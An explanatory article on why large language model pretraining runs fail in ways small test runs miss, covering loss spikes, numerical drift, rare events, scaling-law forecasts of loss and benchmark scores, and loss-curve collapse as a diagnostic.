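# Diagnosing failures that appear only at scale in large language models

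## How scale can expose a failure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, a single long optimisation run over trillions of words. They cannot afford practice runs at the largest scale, so they test their choices on small runs first, but these tests miss some failures. The small runs appear normal, but the large one stops improving on part of its data, or its loss rises suddenly after a long smooth stretch. Diagnosing such a failure means finding its cause and working out which cheaper run, if any, would have shown it.

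### What happens in a pretraining run

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. The training loss is an average over millions of positions, so it can keep falling even when the loss at some positions has stopped falling.

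At each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, the software computes a gradient (the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss), and an optimiser moves the parameters. The learning rate sets how far they move. The usual optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to scale each move. These averages are called the optimiser state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the data, which is enough to resume the run from that point.

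The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of a family of six open models. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 19.9 million tokens at each of its 1.1 million steps. Its learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00015 over the first 3,000 steps, and the software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

The team chose such numbers by testing much smaller models. To set the batch size for their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, they compared two batch sizes on models with widths of 512, 640 and 768 (the width is the length of the vector that represents a token inside the network). The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text, it lowered the loss by 1.1% at one width and 0.4% at another, but raised it by 0.1% at the third. Based on these results,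 the team halved the planned batch size for the largest model, which is eight times as wide as the widest model they had tested. This is ordinary practice, since nobody can sweep the batch size of a 375-billion-parameter model, but it shows how heavily choices for a large model depend on small runs.

### What the failures look like

Loss may stall on one slice of the data, such as a single language or domain, while the overall average keeps improving. A metric may also differ from the value predicted by a scaling law, a formula fitted to small runs. This often happens with benchmark scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Or a finished model may produce degenerate output, such as endless repetition, whenever its input contains one particular token, often one that almost never appeared in the training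 text.

Loss spikes are the best documented case. A loss spike is a sharp rise in training loss above its recent level, after which the loss may or may not recover. When Google's engineers saw spikes while training PaLM, they restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several mechanisms that researchers have proposed since then, but treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open question.

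### The axes of scale

A run can be large in its parameters, its training tokens, its optimiser steps, its context length (how many tokens the model reads at once) or its number of machines, and being large in one doesn't make it large in the others. Tokens equal batch size times steps, so a run with a bigger batch can train on more data in fewer steps. The 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model took fewer steps than the family's smallest member, which has 0.9 billion parameters, so a fault that takes half a million steps to develop could have appeared in the smallest model but not in the largest. Context length can also change separately from the other measures. The team pretrained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and only afterwards lengthened them, eventually to about 500,000, so a failure that needs very long inputs could not have appeared before then.

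A failure may depend on one axis of scale and not the others. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied a lasting divergence that begins after a long period of healthy training and results from slow growth in the output logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). They produced it in models of 28 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model above, by training them on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the standard compute-optimal budget for that size. Short tests on small models would miss this failure, but training a tiny model for a very long time might reveal it. However, the researchers used learning rates far above normal to induce the failure, and they warn that their findings may not fully apply to larger models in natural conditions.

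Adding parameters does not always make a run less stable, either. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* models trained on the same batches in the same order for the same number of steps. The team had to roll back the smaller model 43 times, each time resuming from a checkpoint earlier than the latest, and the larger one 13 times. Learning rate alone does not seem to explain the difference. The 7-billion model ran at twice the rate of the 32-billion model, but a 3.7-billion sibling, trained at a still higher rate on the same corpus in a different order, needed only one rollback.

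### A quantity that crosses a threshold

Some quantities inside a network grow with its size, while the level at which they do harm stays roughly where it was. One can be read off a formula. Many models normalise each internal vector x by dividing it by its root mean square:

y_j = x_j / sqrt((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

where d is the width. A typical output is about 1. If a single coordinate holds nearly all of the vector's length, though, the sum is close to x_j² and the output approaches √d. That ceiling is 39 at a width of 1,536 and 90 at a width of 8,192, so wide models leave room for outliers that narrow ones cannot produce. The *K2-Horizon* team normalised most of their models in smaller groups of coordinates to lower the ceiling, and credit the change with a substantial gain in stability. A low ceiling was clearly not sufficient, since it stood at 32 in the troubled 7-billion model and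 at about 36 in the calmer 32-billion one.

Attention logits provide better evidence for a threshold. In an attention layer, the model compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from the positions it can attend to. Each scaled dot product is a logit that determines how much weight that position gets. When the logits become huge, nearly all the weight goes to a single position. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models of many sizes at many learning rates and found that every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest logit as a function of model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged.

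They then forced large logits on a network of only 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened once the logits reached about 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than the loss of the same network with all its attention and feed-forward layers removed. So logits this large harm even a tiny model, and increasing a model's size raises its logits to that level. Both width and depth contribute, because adding either made the instability more frequent.

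### An error that builds up over many steps

Other failures depend on the length of the training run and hardly at all on the model's size. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8, an eight-bit number format. Earlier researchers had declared FP8 workable after tests of up to 100 billion tokens. In the 2025 run, the loss matched that of a 16-bit run until about 200 billion tokens and then diverged.

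"Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs" traces the divergence to SwiGLU, a common activation function that multiplies two projections of its input x, roughly (x·w1)(x·w2) when the second projection is large. The product stays moderate while the weight vectors w1 and w2 point in unrelated directions, but it grows as the square of the input if they line up. The paper shows that the usual penalty on large weights pushes the two vectors into line once the inputs are big enough. In the channel it tracked, their correlation rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, so a 100-billion-token test of the same model would have missed the failure. The outputs then became too extreme for the eight-bit format. Keeping just the SwiGLU output in 16 bits removed the divergence, which is good evidence that SwiGLU was the cause.

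A slow change in the weights builds up there, and a 16-bit run can absorb it. Rounding errors can also amplify themselves. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 450-million-parameter model that looked normal for 25 billion tokens. Meanwhile, small rounding errors in the attention gradient were driving up the attention logits in two layers, and the larger keys that came with them magnified the errors. The gradient grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 nats above that of a matched run with 32-bit attention. The run didn't crash or produce an invalid number that might have alerted anyone.

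The same delay occurs in production runs. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching the 8-billion-parameter version of an open multilingual model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, which increased training speed by 26%. Training stayed stable for another 300 billion tokens before the loss rose. The team then rolled the run back and continued without FP8.

### A rare event that gets more chances

Some failures need an unlucky step: a machine returns a wrong result, say, or an unusual batch arrives while the weights are in a fragile state. Suppose that such an event strikes with probability p = 1/100,000 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one event in n steps is

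1 − (1 − p)^n

In a test of 10,000 steps, the event has a 9.5% chance of occurring at least once, so about nine tests in ten will look clean. In a run of 1.1 million steps, it should occur np = 11 times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is about e^(−11), or one in 60,000. The failure can therefore appear in the real run after a clean test even if the model has not changed.

The rate is a realistic one. In the four steadiest *K2-Horizon* runs the team rolled back at most 1.2 times per 100,000 steps. (A rollback is an engineering decision, so it measures the underlying events only roughly.)

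A clean short test is therefore weak evidence that a long run will be clean. If no events occur in n steps, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean steps, that bound is 30 events per 100,000 steps, which would mean 330 events during the long run. To have a 95% chance of catching the one-in-100,000 event, a developer needs about 300,000 steps of testing. Thirty separate runs of 10,000 steps would work as well as one long run for catching a rare event, but no number of short runs from scratch will reveal a slow build-up.

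If the event affects individual machines, exposure is the number of machines times the number of steps. A fault that occurs once per 10 million machine-steps will occur on average once per 100,000 steps in a 100-machine run, but a 10,000-step test on a single machine has only a 0.1% chance of showing it. Real events are also not independent. At one point in the 375-billion-parameter run, the loss spiked again at nearly the same step in five of the six attempts that got that far. Such clustering doesn't change the average number of events, but it makes stretches without one more likely, so a clean test is even weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

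### A setting that no longer fits

A large run can also fail because it reuses a setting that was right for a small one. In the *K2-Horizon* sweeps, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the parameter count, so the 0.9-billion-parameter model used 0.0008 and the 32-billion-parameter model used 0.00015. Using the small model's rate for the large one would have made it about five times too high.

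A default setting that works in small models can cause problems in larger ones. AdamW divides each update by the root of its running average of squared gradients plus a constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero and which most people leave at 10^(−8). Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models grow, and that in a 4.8-billion-parameter model their typical size was also about 10^(−8). At that point epsilon makes up about half of the divisor, so the update is about half as large as it should be, and it shrinks further as the gradients do. Lowering epsilon to 10^(−15) improved the loss. They saw this at a learning rate of 0.3, about two thousand times the rate used for the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, so the result is better evidence of a trend than of a current problem in ordinary runs.

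Researchers disagree about how much this route matters. Wortsman and colleagues found that the loss becomes more sensitive to the learning rate as models grow. Lourie and colleagues report that sensitivity to such settings fades. In their experiments, the share of randomly drawn configurations that landed within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The two results may well be compatible. Wortsman's measure is an average over learning rates up to 0.3, including rates at which training diverges, while Lourie's is the share of settings that are nearly optimal. As models grow, the range of good settings could widen even as training begins to diverge at lower learning rates. Lourie's largest model has 268 million parameters, far fewer than the models people worry about.

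### A failure that was there all along

Sometimes a failure found at scale was already present in the small runs, but nobody had measured it there. Grammar provides clear examples because researchers can test each pattern separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other breaks a rule. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a model trained on only 100 million words. Where it preferred the wrong sentences, the preference had usually appeared early in training and then stayed. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) followed a 124-million-parameter model over as many as 10 billion tokens and found patterns that it never learned. Many current models with strong average scores also fail badly on particular patterns. A developer who looked only at the average in the small runs, and first broke it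 down by pattern in the large one, would blame scale for a failure that the small runs also had.

Small runs can also mislead if they are badly tuned. Lourie and colleagues could not fit a reliable scaling law when they tried 16 configurations at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A large run might look broken only because the forecast from poorly tuned runs was wrong. Before looking for a cause that depends on scale, it is worth running the new measurement on the old small checkpoints and checking how well the runs that produced them were tuned.

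## Training loss that departs from its forecast

Before a large training run starts, developers usually forecast its loss from smaller runs. The residual is the measured loss minus this forecast, so a positive residual means the model is doing worse than expected. Whether that indicates a fault depends first on how accurate the forecast was.

### Making the forecast

Most forecasts come from some version of one formula:

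L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Researchers call E the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss.

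Suppose the constants are E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which are invented but realistic. A model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens then has a loss of 1.7 + 0.762 + 0.995 = 3.457 nats. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the loss is 1.7 + 0.159 + 0.274 = 2.133 nats. The larger run uses 10,000 times the compute, and E accounts for most of its loss.

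Developers estimate the five constants from a ladder, a series of small runs of increasing size. They train each model to the end of its schedule, measure its final loss, and fit the formula to all the measurements at once. Then they put in the N and D of the large run to get the forecast. They can estimate an error band by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the ladder and seeing how much the forecast varies. They also need to allow for seed noise, the variation between runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which draws on more than 1,000 fitted laws, reports that results vary enough between seeds that training several small models is sometimes more useful than training one large one. It also found that including losses from intermediate checkpoints makes the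 fits substantially more accurate.

Many ladders train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, such as 20. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) showed that this makes the fit fragile. If D = 20N and the exponents a and b are nearly equal, the two terms shrink at nearly the same rate along the ladder, so the fit can determine only their sum. With a = b = 0.3, for example, the constants A = 400 and B = 400 give practically the same loss for every model on the ladder as A = 200 and B = 891. But for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 680 tokens per parameter, about what the 32-billion K2-Horizon model received, the two forecasts differ by 0.09 nats, so a healthy run could show a residual of that size.

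### One residual, with numbers

Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model above finishes at a loss of 2.163 instead of the forecast 2.133, a residual of +0.030 nats. Suppose also that the final loss of a 1-billion-parameter model has a standard deviation of 0.004 nats across seeds. The residual is 7.5 times that standard deviation, far too large for seed noise alone to explain. The noise estimate has to come from small models because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the large run.

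The residual could still come from an error in the forecast. If the ladder runs from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the large run uses 100 times the compute of the largest model on it. At that distance the forecast depends heavily on E, which the ladder barely constrains. Raising E from 1.70 to 1.80, and adjusting the rest of the curve so that it still passes through the smallest and largest models, moves the curve by only 0.007 nats in the middle of the ladder. That is less than two standard deviations of seed noise, so a handful of runs might not rule out the higher value. But the forecast for the large run rises from 2.13 to 2.16, which removes nearly all of the residual.

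Standard error bands tend to understate this problem. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in a simulation that ordinary least-squares intervals are too narrow at compute budgets larger than those of the fitted runs. The intervals assume that the formula is correct, and a slightly wrong formula causes the largest errors when it is extrapolated. A residual just outside such a band is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Developers can estimate the error more realistically by leaving the largest runs out of the fit and checking how well it predicts them.

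### Forecasts published in advance

Once a run has finished, a forecaster can easily pick the ladder runs and formula that happen to give the right answer. Marin, an open model-building project at Open Athena, avoids this by publishing its forecasts beforehand. *About Delphi* reports that the project predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. Marin also released models trained with several seeds at three of the larger compute budgets, so outsiders can measure seed noise close to the scale of the forecast.

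The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reported that the actual loss was within 1% of that figure. According to a news aggregator's summary printed with Liang's post, the loss was lower than forecast, which would make the residual negative and at most about 0.023 in magnitude.

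That is a good forecast, but a 1% tolerance is loose enough to miss large faults. With the invented constants above, a 10-billion-parameter model that finishes 1% over its forecast has only matched a healthy run that used 27% less compute. A model that finishes 0.2% over has matched one that used about 6% less. A fault that wasted a fifth of the compute could therefore pass a 1% check. If the forecast was also too pessimistic, as the aggregator's summary implies, a fault that wasted even more could go unnoticed.

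Marin has since tried a much larger run, with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) and 18 trillion tokens. This time the team predicted the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). In early September, a couple of weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was in line with the team's predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). Hall's remark covers only the opening weeks, so it provides little evidence about the final score.

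A fixed benchmark makes sense as the target because the training text changed during the run. Dial's loss plot marks two changes to the data mixture and two extensions of the context length, and either can move the training loss without the model getting worse. In the 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* run, the loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on one mixture and 1.10 over the first 100 steps on the next. The team had also discarded the optimiser state and restarted the learning rate from near zero, which may account for some of the jump, but the loss was still 0.98 at the end of the run, 240,000 steps later. A forecast fitted to the old mixture would have shown a large residual even if nothing was wrong.

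### Comparing whole loss curves

A residual at the end of a run arrives after the developer has spent the money. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to compare runs of different sizes along their whole length. They rescale both axes of each loss curve. The horizontal axis becomes x, the fraction of the planned training completed, and the vertical axis becomes the reducible loss at that point divided by the reducible loss at the end:

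ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Every curve now ends at 1. If the developer has scaled the settings well, the curves also lie almost on top of each other before the end, an overlap called scaling collapse.

The scaling formula explains why it happens, at least when the learning rate is constant. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest where a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. In every run that follows this rule, large or small, the parameter term and the data term therefore end in the same proportion. Only the data term changes during the run, and at fraction x it is x^(−b) times its final value. Substituting gives

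ℓ(x) = (b + a·x^(−b)) / (a + b)

and N has dropped out. With the invented constants, every model is 12% above its final reducible loss at the halfway point, whatever its size. The derivation treats the loss partway through a run as the final loss of a shorter run, which is wrong once the learning rate decays. Qiu and colleagues found that decay bends the curves, but by nearly the same amount at every size, so they still overlap.

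The collapse deviation Δ(x) measures the overlap. It is the standard deviation of ℓ(x) across model sizes and seeds, divided by the mean. The noise floor σ(x) is the relative variation in reducible loss when only the seed changes. With a constant learning rate, Δ is about as large as σ, so model size adds little to the spread caused by the seeds. With a learning rate that decays to zero, Δ falls below σ, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

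Loss curves from models of different sizes can agree more closely than repeated runs of the same model because each curve is divided by its own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance 80% of the way through training usually still has a high loss at the end, so the division cancels most of that deviation. Only the noise picked up between that point and the end remains, and a small learning rate adds little. Dividing by the average final loss across seeds would remove this advantage.

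Badly scaled settings break the overlap because they change how fast a large model learns relative to the planned length of its training. Qiu and colleagues normally used μP, a rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. When they gave every width the same learning rate instead, the curves separated, even among small networks with nearly identical final losses. In another test they gave the larger models too much data by letting D grow as N^1.2 rather than N^1.02. The data term then made up a smaller share of a large model's final loss, so its curve dropped early, flattened and lay below the others. The final losses were barely worse, which suggests that the shape of the curve is the more sensitive test. However, their transformers had only 10 to 80 million parameters and were trained on images and chess games, not ordinary text.

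### Celerity and the fault in the loss code

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, took the method to language models at Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips. They found that the curves collapse if the models share the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same AdamW timescale,

τ = 1/(ηλT)

where η is the peak learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights) and T the number of steps. Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, so an old update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps, and τ expresses this memory as a fraction of the run. In the 32-billion K2-Horizon run, it was about 111,000 steps out of 1.1 million, or 0.10. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay or batch size of a 610-million-parameter model, the curves with the same τ had nearly the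 same shape, whichever setting they had varied.

The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse onto a single curve, because both τ and the number of tokens per parameter differ across the family. Those runs are not considered failures. When a larger model's curve does not overlap a smaller model's, it may only mean that the smaller model was not a valid reference.

Bergsma and colleagues divide by the final loss without subtracting E, and report that this aligns their curves best. By the derivation above, subtracting E should work better, because E makes up more of a large model's loss than of a small one's. Qiu and colleagues did get their best overlap by subtracting it. It isn't clear why the two sets of experiments disagree.

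Under these conditions, the Cerebras team trained the Celerity family of models, with 300 million, 500 million, 900 million, 1.8 billion and 3.9 billion parameters. They trained at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter and compared the loss curves within each ratio. At 80, the curves overlapped closely. At 20, they differed slightly at the start, which the team attributes to warmup taking up a different share of each run. At 234, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training because their training loss fell unusually fast, while their loss on held-out text stayed on its projected course. Memorisation of repeated text would produce that pattern, and a developer who watched only the training loss might mistake it for a real improvement.

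The final loss isn't known until a run ends, so the team can't divide by it during training. They considered forecasting it from smaller models but instead used a method they call early-align. They choose the divisor that best fits the new curve to the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training, then watch for a gap between the two curves after that. The divisor also serves as an estimate of the final loss. In separate tuning experiments, the same kind of alignment let them pick a near-best weight decay for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 30% of training, and for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10%.

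Early-align can't detect a fault that has raised the loss by a steady percentage since before the 25% mark, because the divisor rises by the same percentage and no gap appears. A fault present from the first step, like the one that led Hugging Face to restart its SmolLM3 run, could therefore go undetected. Comparing the divisor with a separate forecast of the final loss should expose such a fault, since the divisor would be higher than the forecast.

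The fault the Celerity team did find began later. It affected their first attempt at the 1.8-billion-parameter model in the 234 band, a run of about 420 billion tokens. Even after smoothing, a rise in the training loss was visible only in the last 10% of the run. The team then compared the curve with the 500-million-parameter model's and saw that the two had begun to diverge near 60%, roughly 125 billion tokens earlier. The job had restarted on a new compute allocation at that point, so the team did not waste time searching the late data for a problem.

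They measured how far the loss strayed from the reference curve at different batch sizes. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which appeared only at certain microbatch sizes (a microbatch is the part of a batch that the hardware processes in one go). They fixed the code and restarted from a point before the gap opened, and the new run followed the reference closely. Their account doesn't make clear whether anyone was watching the gap when it opened. The case is strong evidence that a reference curve can show when a fault began, but weaker evidence that it will alert people in time.

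### The K2-Horizon curves

*K2-Horizon* tested collapse on much larger runs in 2026. It compared dense models of 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters with a 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The team took the median loss in the last 1% of each run, divided the whole curve by it, and plotted the result against the share of post-warmup training completed. The four curves nearly coincide.

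Dividing each loss curve by its final value makes the endpoints agree automatically. The earlier parts could still differ, so their agreement is informative, but only about the curves' shape. If one model's loss had been 5% too high at every step, the division would have removed the excess and left the same curve. The team also could not do this check during training, because it did not know the divisor until each run was over.

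The plot also omits many loss spikes because it shows only the training steps that led to the final models. The 7-billion-parameter model, which was often rolled back, had 106 episodes of spiking loss on stretches that the team later discarded. Its curve fits the others partly because the team had removed its worst stretches.

The team calls the result consistent with the Cerebras work, but does not discuss that the models also differed in both tokens per active parameter and τ. All four saw the same number of tokens, so the tokens per active parameter ranged from about 680 for the 32-billion model to 5,800 for the 3.7-billion one, and their settings imply values of τ from 0.10 down to 0.04. The team scaled τ with the tokens per parameter on purpose, which may well have kept each model near its best setting, but Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves change shape when either quantity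 changes. Perhaps with this much data per parameter all the curves are so flat for most of the run that the differences are hard to see in a plot of unsmoothed losses. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### From a residual to a cause

Even if the residual is real, its size does not identify its cause. Suppose the forecast in the worked example was right. According to the formula, the residual of +0.030 nats could arise if 31% of the tokens had added nothing to training, perhaps because they were duplicates, if 40% of the parameters had been useless, or if the text had been slightly harder to predict than the ladder's, which raises E. A learning rate that did not suit the larger model could also produce this residual, though the formula has no term for it. A fault confined to one slice of the data is harder even to detect, because a language that makes up 2% of the tokens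 would have to get 1.5 nats worse to move the average by 0.030.

Deviations from the forecast can also cancel. If a new data mixture lowers the loss by 0.030 and a bug raises it by the same amount, the residual is zero and the developer has no reason to look for the bug.

A gap between the loss and its forecast that opens abruptly suggests that something changed at about that step, while one that has widened since the beginning fits a badly scaled setting better. But a restart can change several things at once. In the Celerity run, the timing of the gap fit a faulty machine in the new allocation just as well as an error in the code. The extra runs at different batch sizes were needed to distinguish the two.

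## Benchmark scores that depart from their forecast

A model can finish training with the loss its developers predicted and still miss their predicted benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most developers forecast a score by predicting the large run's loss with a scaling law, then converting that loss into a score with a curve fitted to smaller models. Either step can fail, and a fault in the evaluation can also give a low score to a model that works properly.

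### From compute to loss to score

The *K2-Horizon* team used a two-step forecast to choose among three training mixes, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in instructions with answers. They first trained 33 models of 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on each mix, measured the loss on several kinds of held-out text and fitted a scaling law to each kind. They extrapolated these laws to 31 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, about 20 times the parameters and 340 times the tokens of the largest runs in the fit. In the second step, they converted the predicted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, using linear regressions fitted to older checkpoints of up to 7 billion parameters.

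At 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix averaged 40.5 points and the web-heavy mix 36.6. The forecast for 31 billion parameters reversed the order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The team followed the forecast and never trained the instruction-heavy mix at full scale, so the reversal remains a prediction.

More often, the second step uses an S-shaped curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind this: that the average loss is enough to predict every score, and that a logistic curve describes the relationship. For a question with four options, such a curve might be

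score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(10(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at which the model is halfway between guessing and perfection. The steepness of 10 is invented. At L₀, an extra 0.030 nats of loss, the residual from the earlier worked example, costs 5.6 points. At a loss 0.4 nats higher, where the model is barely better than chance, it costs only 0.3 points. The curve therefore magnifies errors in the loss forecast in some places and hides them in others. If every small run sits on the flat part, the fit can put the rise almost anywhere.

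The average loss can also leave out something that affects the score, such as the probabilities of wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.03. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.07. Its loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it still picks the wrong one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) therefore replaces the average loss with quantities measured on the task itself, including the model's confidence in wrong answers.

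Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two steps compound each other's errors, and predict scores directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The team fitted the formula to runs at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

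The 2.3-point gap between the K2-Horizon mixes is hardly larger than that average error, and the K2-Horizon forecast extrapolated much further. But errors that affect all the mixes equally would cancel in a comparison between them, so the ranking may still be right.

### A jump made by the metric

Some scores jump because of the way the benchmark marks answers. Under exact match, an answer earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each of n tokens right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, its chance of producing the whole answer is p^n. For an answer of 20 tokens:

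| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Raising the per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 triples the score, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. At an accuracy of 0.50, the model would answer about one question in a million correctly, so it would score zero on a benchmark of ordinary size and a developer would see no sign of progress.

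The same arithmetic magnifies small faults when answers are long. An extra 0.030 nats of loss on each token of a 20-token answer multiplies exact match by exp(−20 × 0.030), or 0.55, so a forecast of 36% becomes a measured 20%. On a one-token answer, the same fault would lower the score by only 3% of its value. Before looking for a dramatic cause, a developer can estimate the extra loss per token by taking the natural logarithm of the forecast over the measured score and dividing by the number of tokens in the answer. Here the result is about 0.03 nats, which may be small enough to have gone unnoticed in the training curve.

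### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models performed at chance until they reached some scale and then improved suddenly. They called such abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. They argued that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match produce the jumps, and that a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, would show smooth progress.

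The reply is right about exact match, as the table shows, but it does not explain jumps that later researchers found. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used a continuous measure based on probabilities and still found jumps on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on CommonsenseQA. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) scored 56 models on the probability they gave the right option relative to the others. Under this measure, scores on a set of questions in Persian improved smoothly, but scores on MMLU and an arithmetic test still rose sharply.

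Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by how badly the smaller models had done on them. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and later rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Before the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the average flat. The jump began at about the scale where scores on the easy questions started to rise again.

Sorting the questions by difficulty may itself produce part of this pattern. A very weak model gives every option about the same probability, so all the groups start with similar scores. As small models become more confident in the guesses they share, their scores rise on questions where the guess is right and fall on questions where it is wrong. The sorting labels the first set easy and the second hard. The rises and falls could still offset each other and keep the average flat, but they would reflect shared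 guesses more than difficulty.

A metric can create a jump in benchmark scores on its own, but on some tasks the jump remains under a better metric. Researchers don't yet know why, or how far in advance they can predict it.

### How many scores are predictable?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had related benchmark scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, which is the 39% mentioned earlier. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly. The test was strict because it required a score to be a linear function of the transformed loss, so an S-shaped rise counted as irregular even though a different formula might have fitted it.

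They also found that the text used to measure loss could change which models scored better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on C4, another web corpus, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the reverse was true. This is probably because RedPajama includes more code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily making it better at conversation. A developer who changes the training data but keeps the old conversion from loss to score can therefore get a large residual even when nothing is wrong with the model.

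Details of the evaluation also affect whether scores follow a trend. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range. This limitation of the experiment could be fixed by using models with a wider range of losses.

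Krajewski and colleagues report a more hopeful result, but under easier conditions. They used one family of models and 12 popular benchmarks, and excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit. A developer who has a consistent recipe and whose small models already do better than chance can probably forecast many scores to within a few points. Neither result helps much with forecasting scores on a task that every small model fails.

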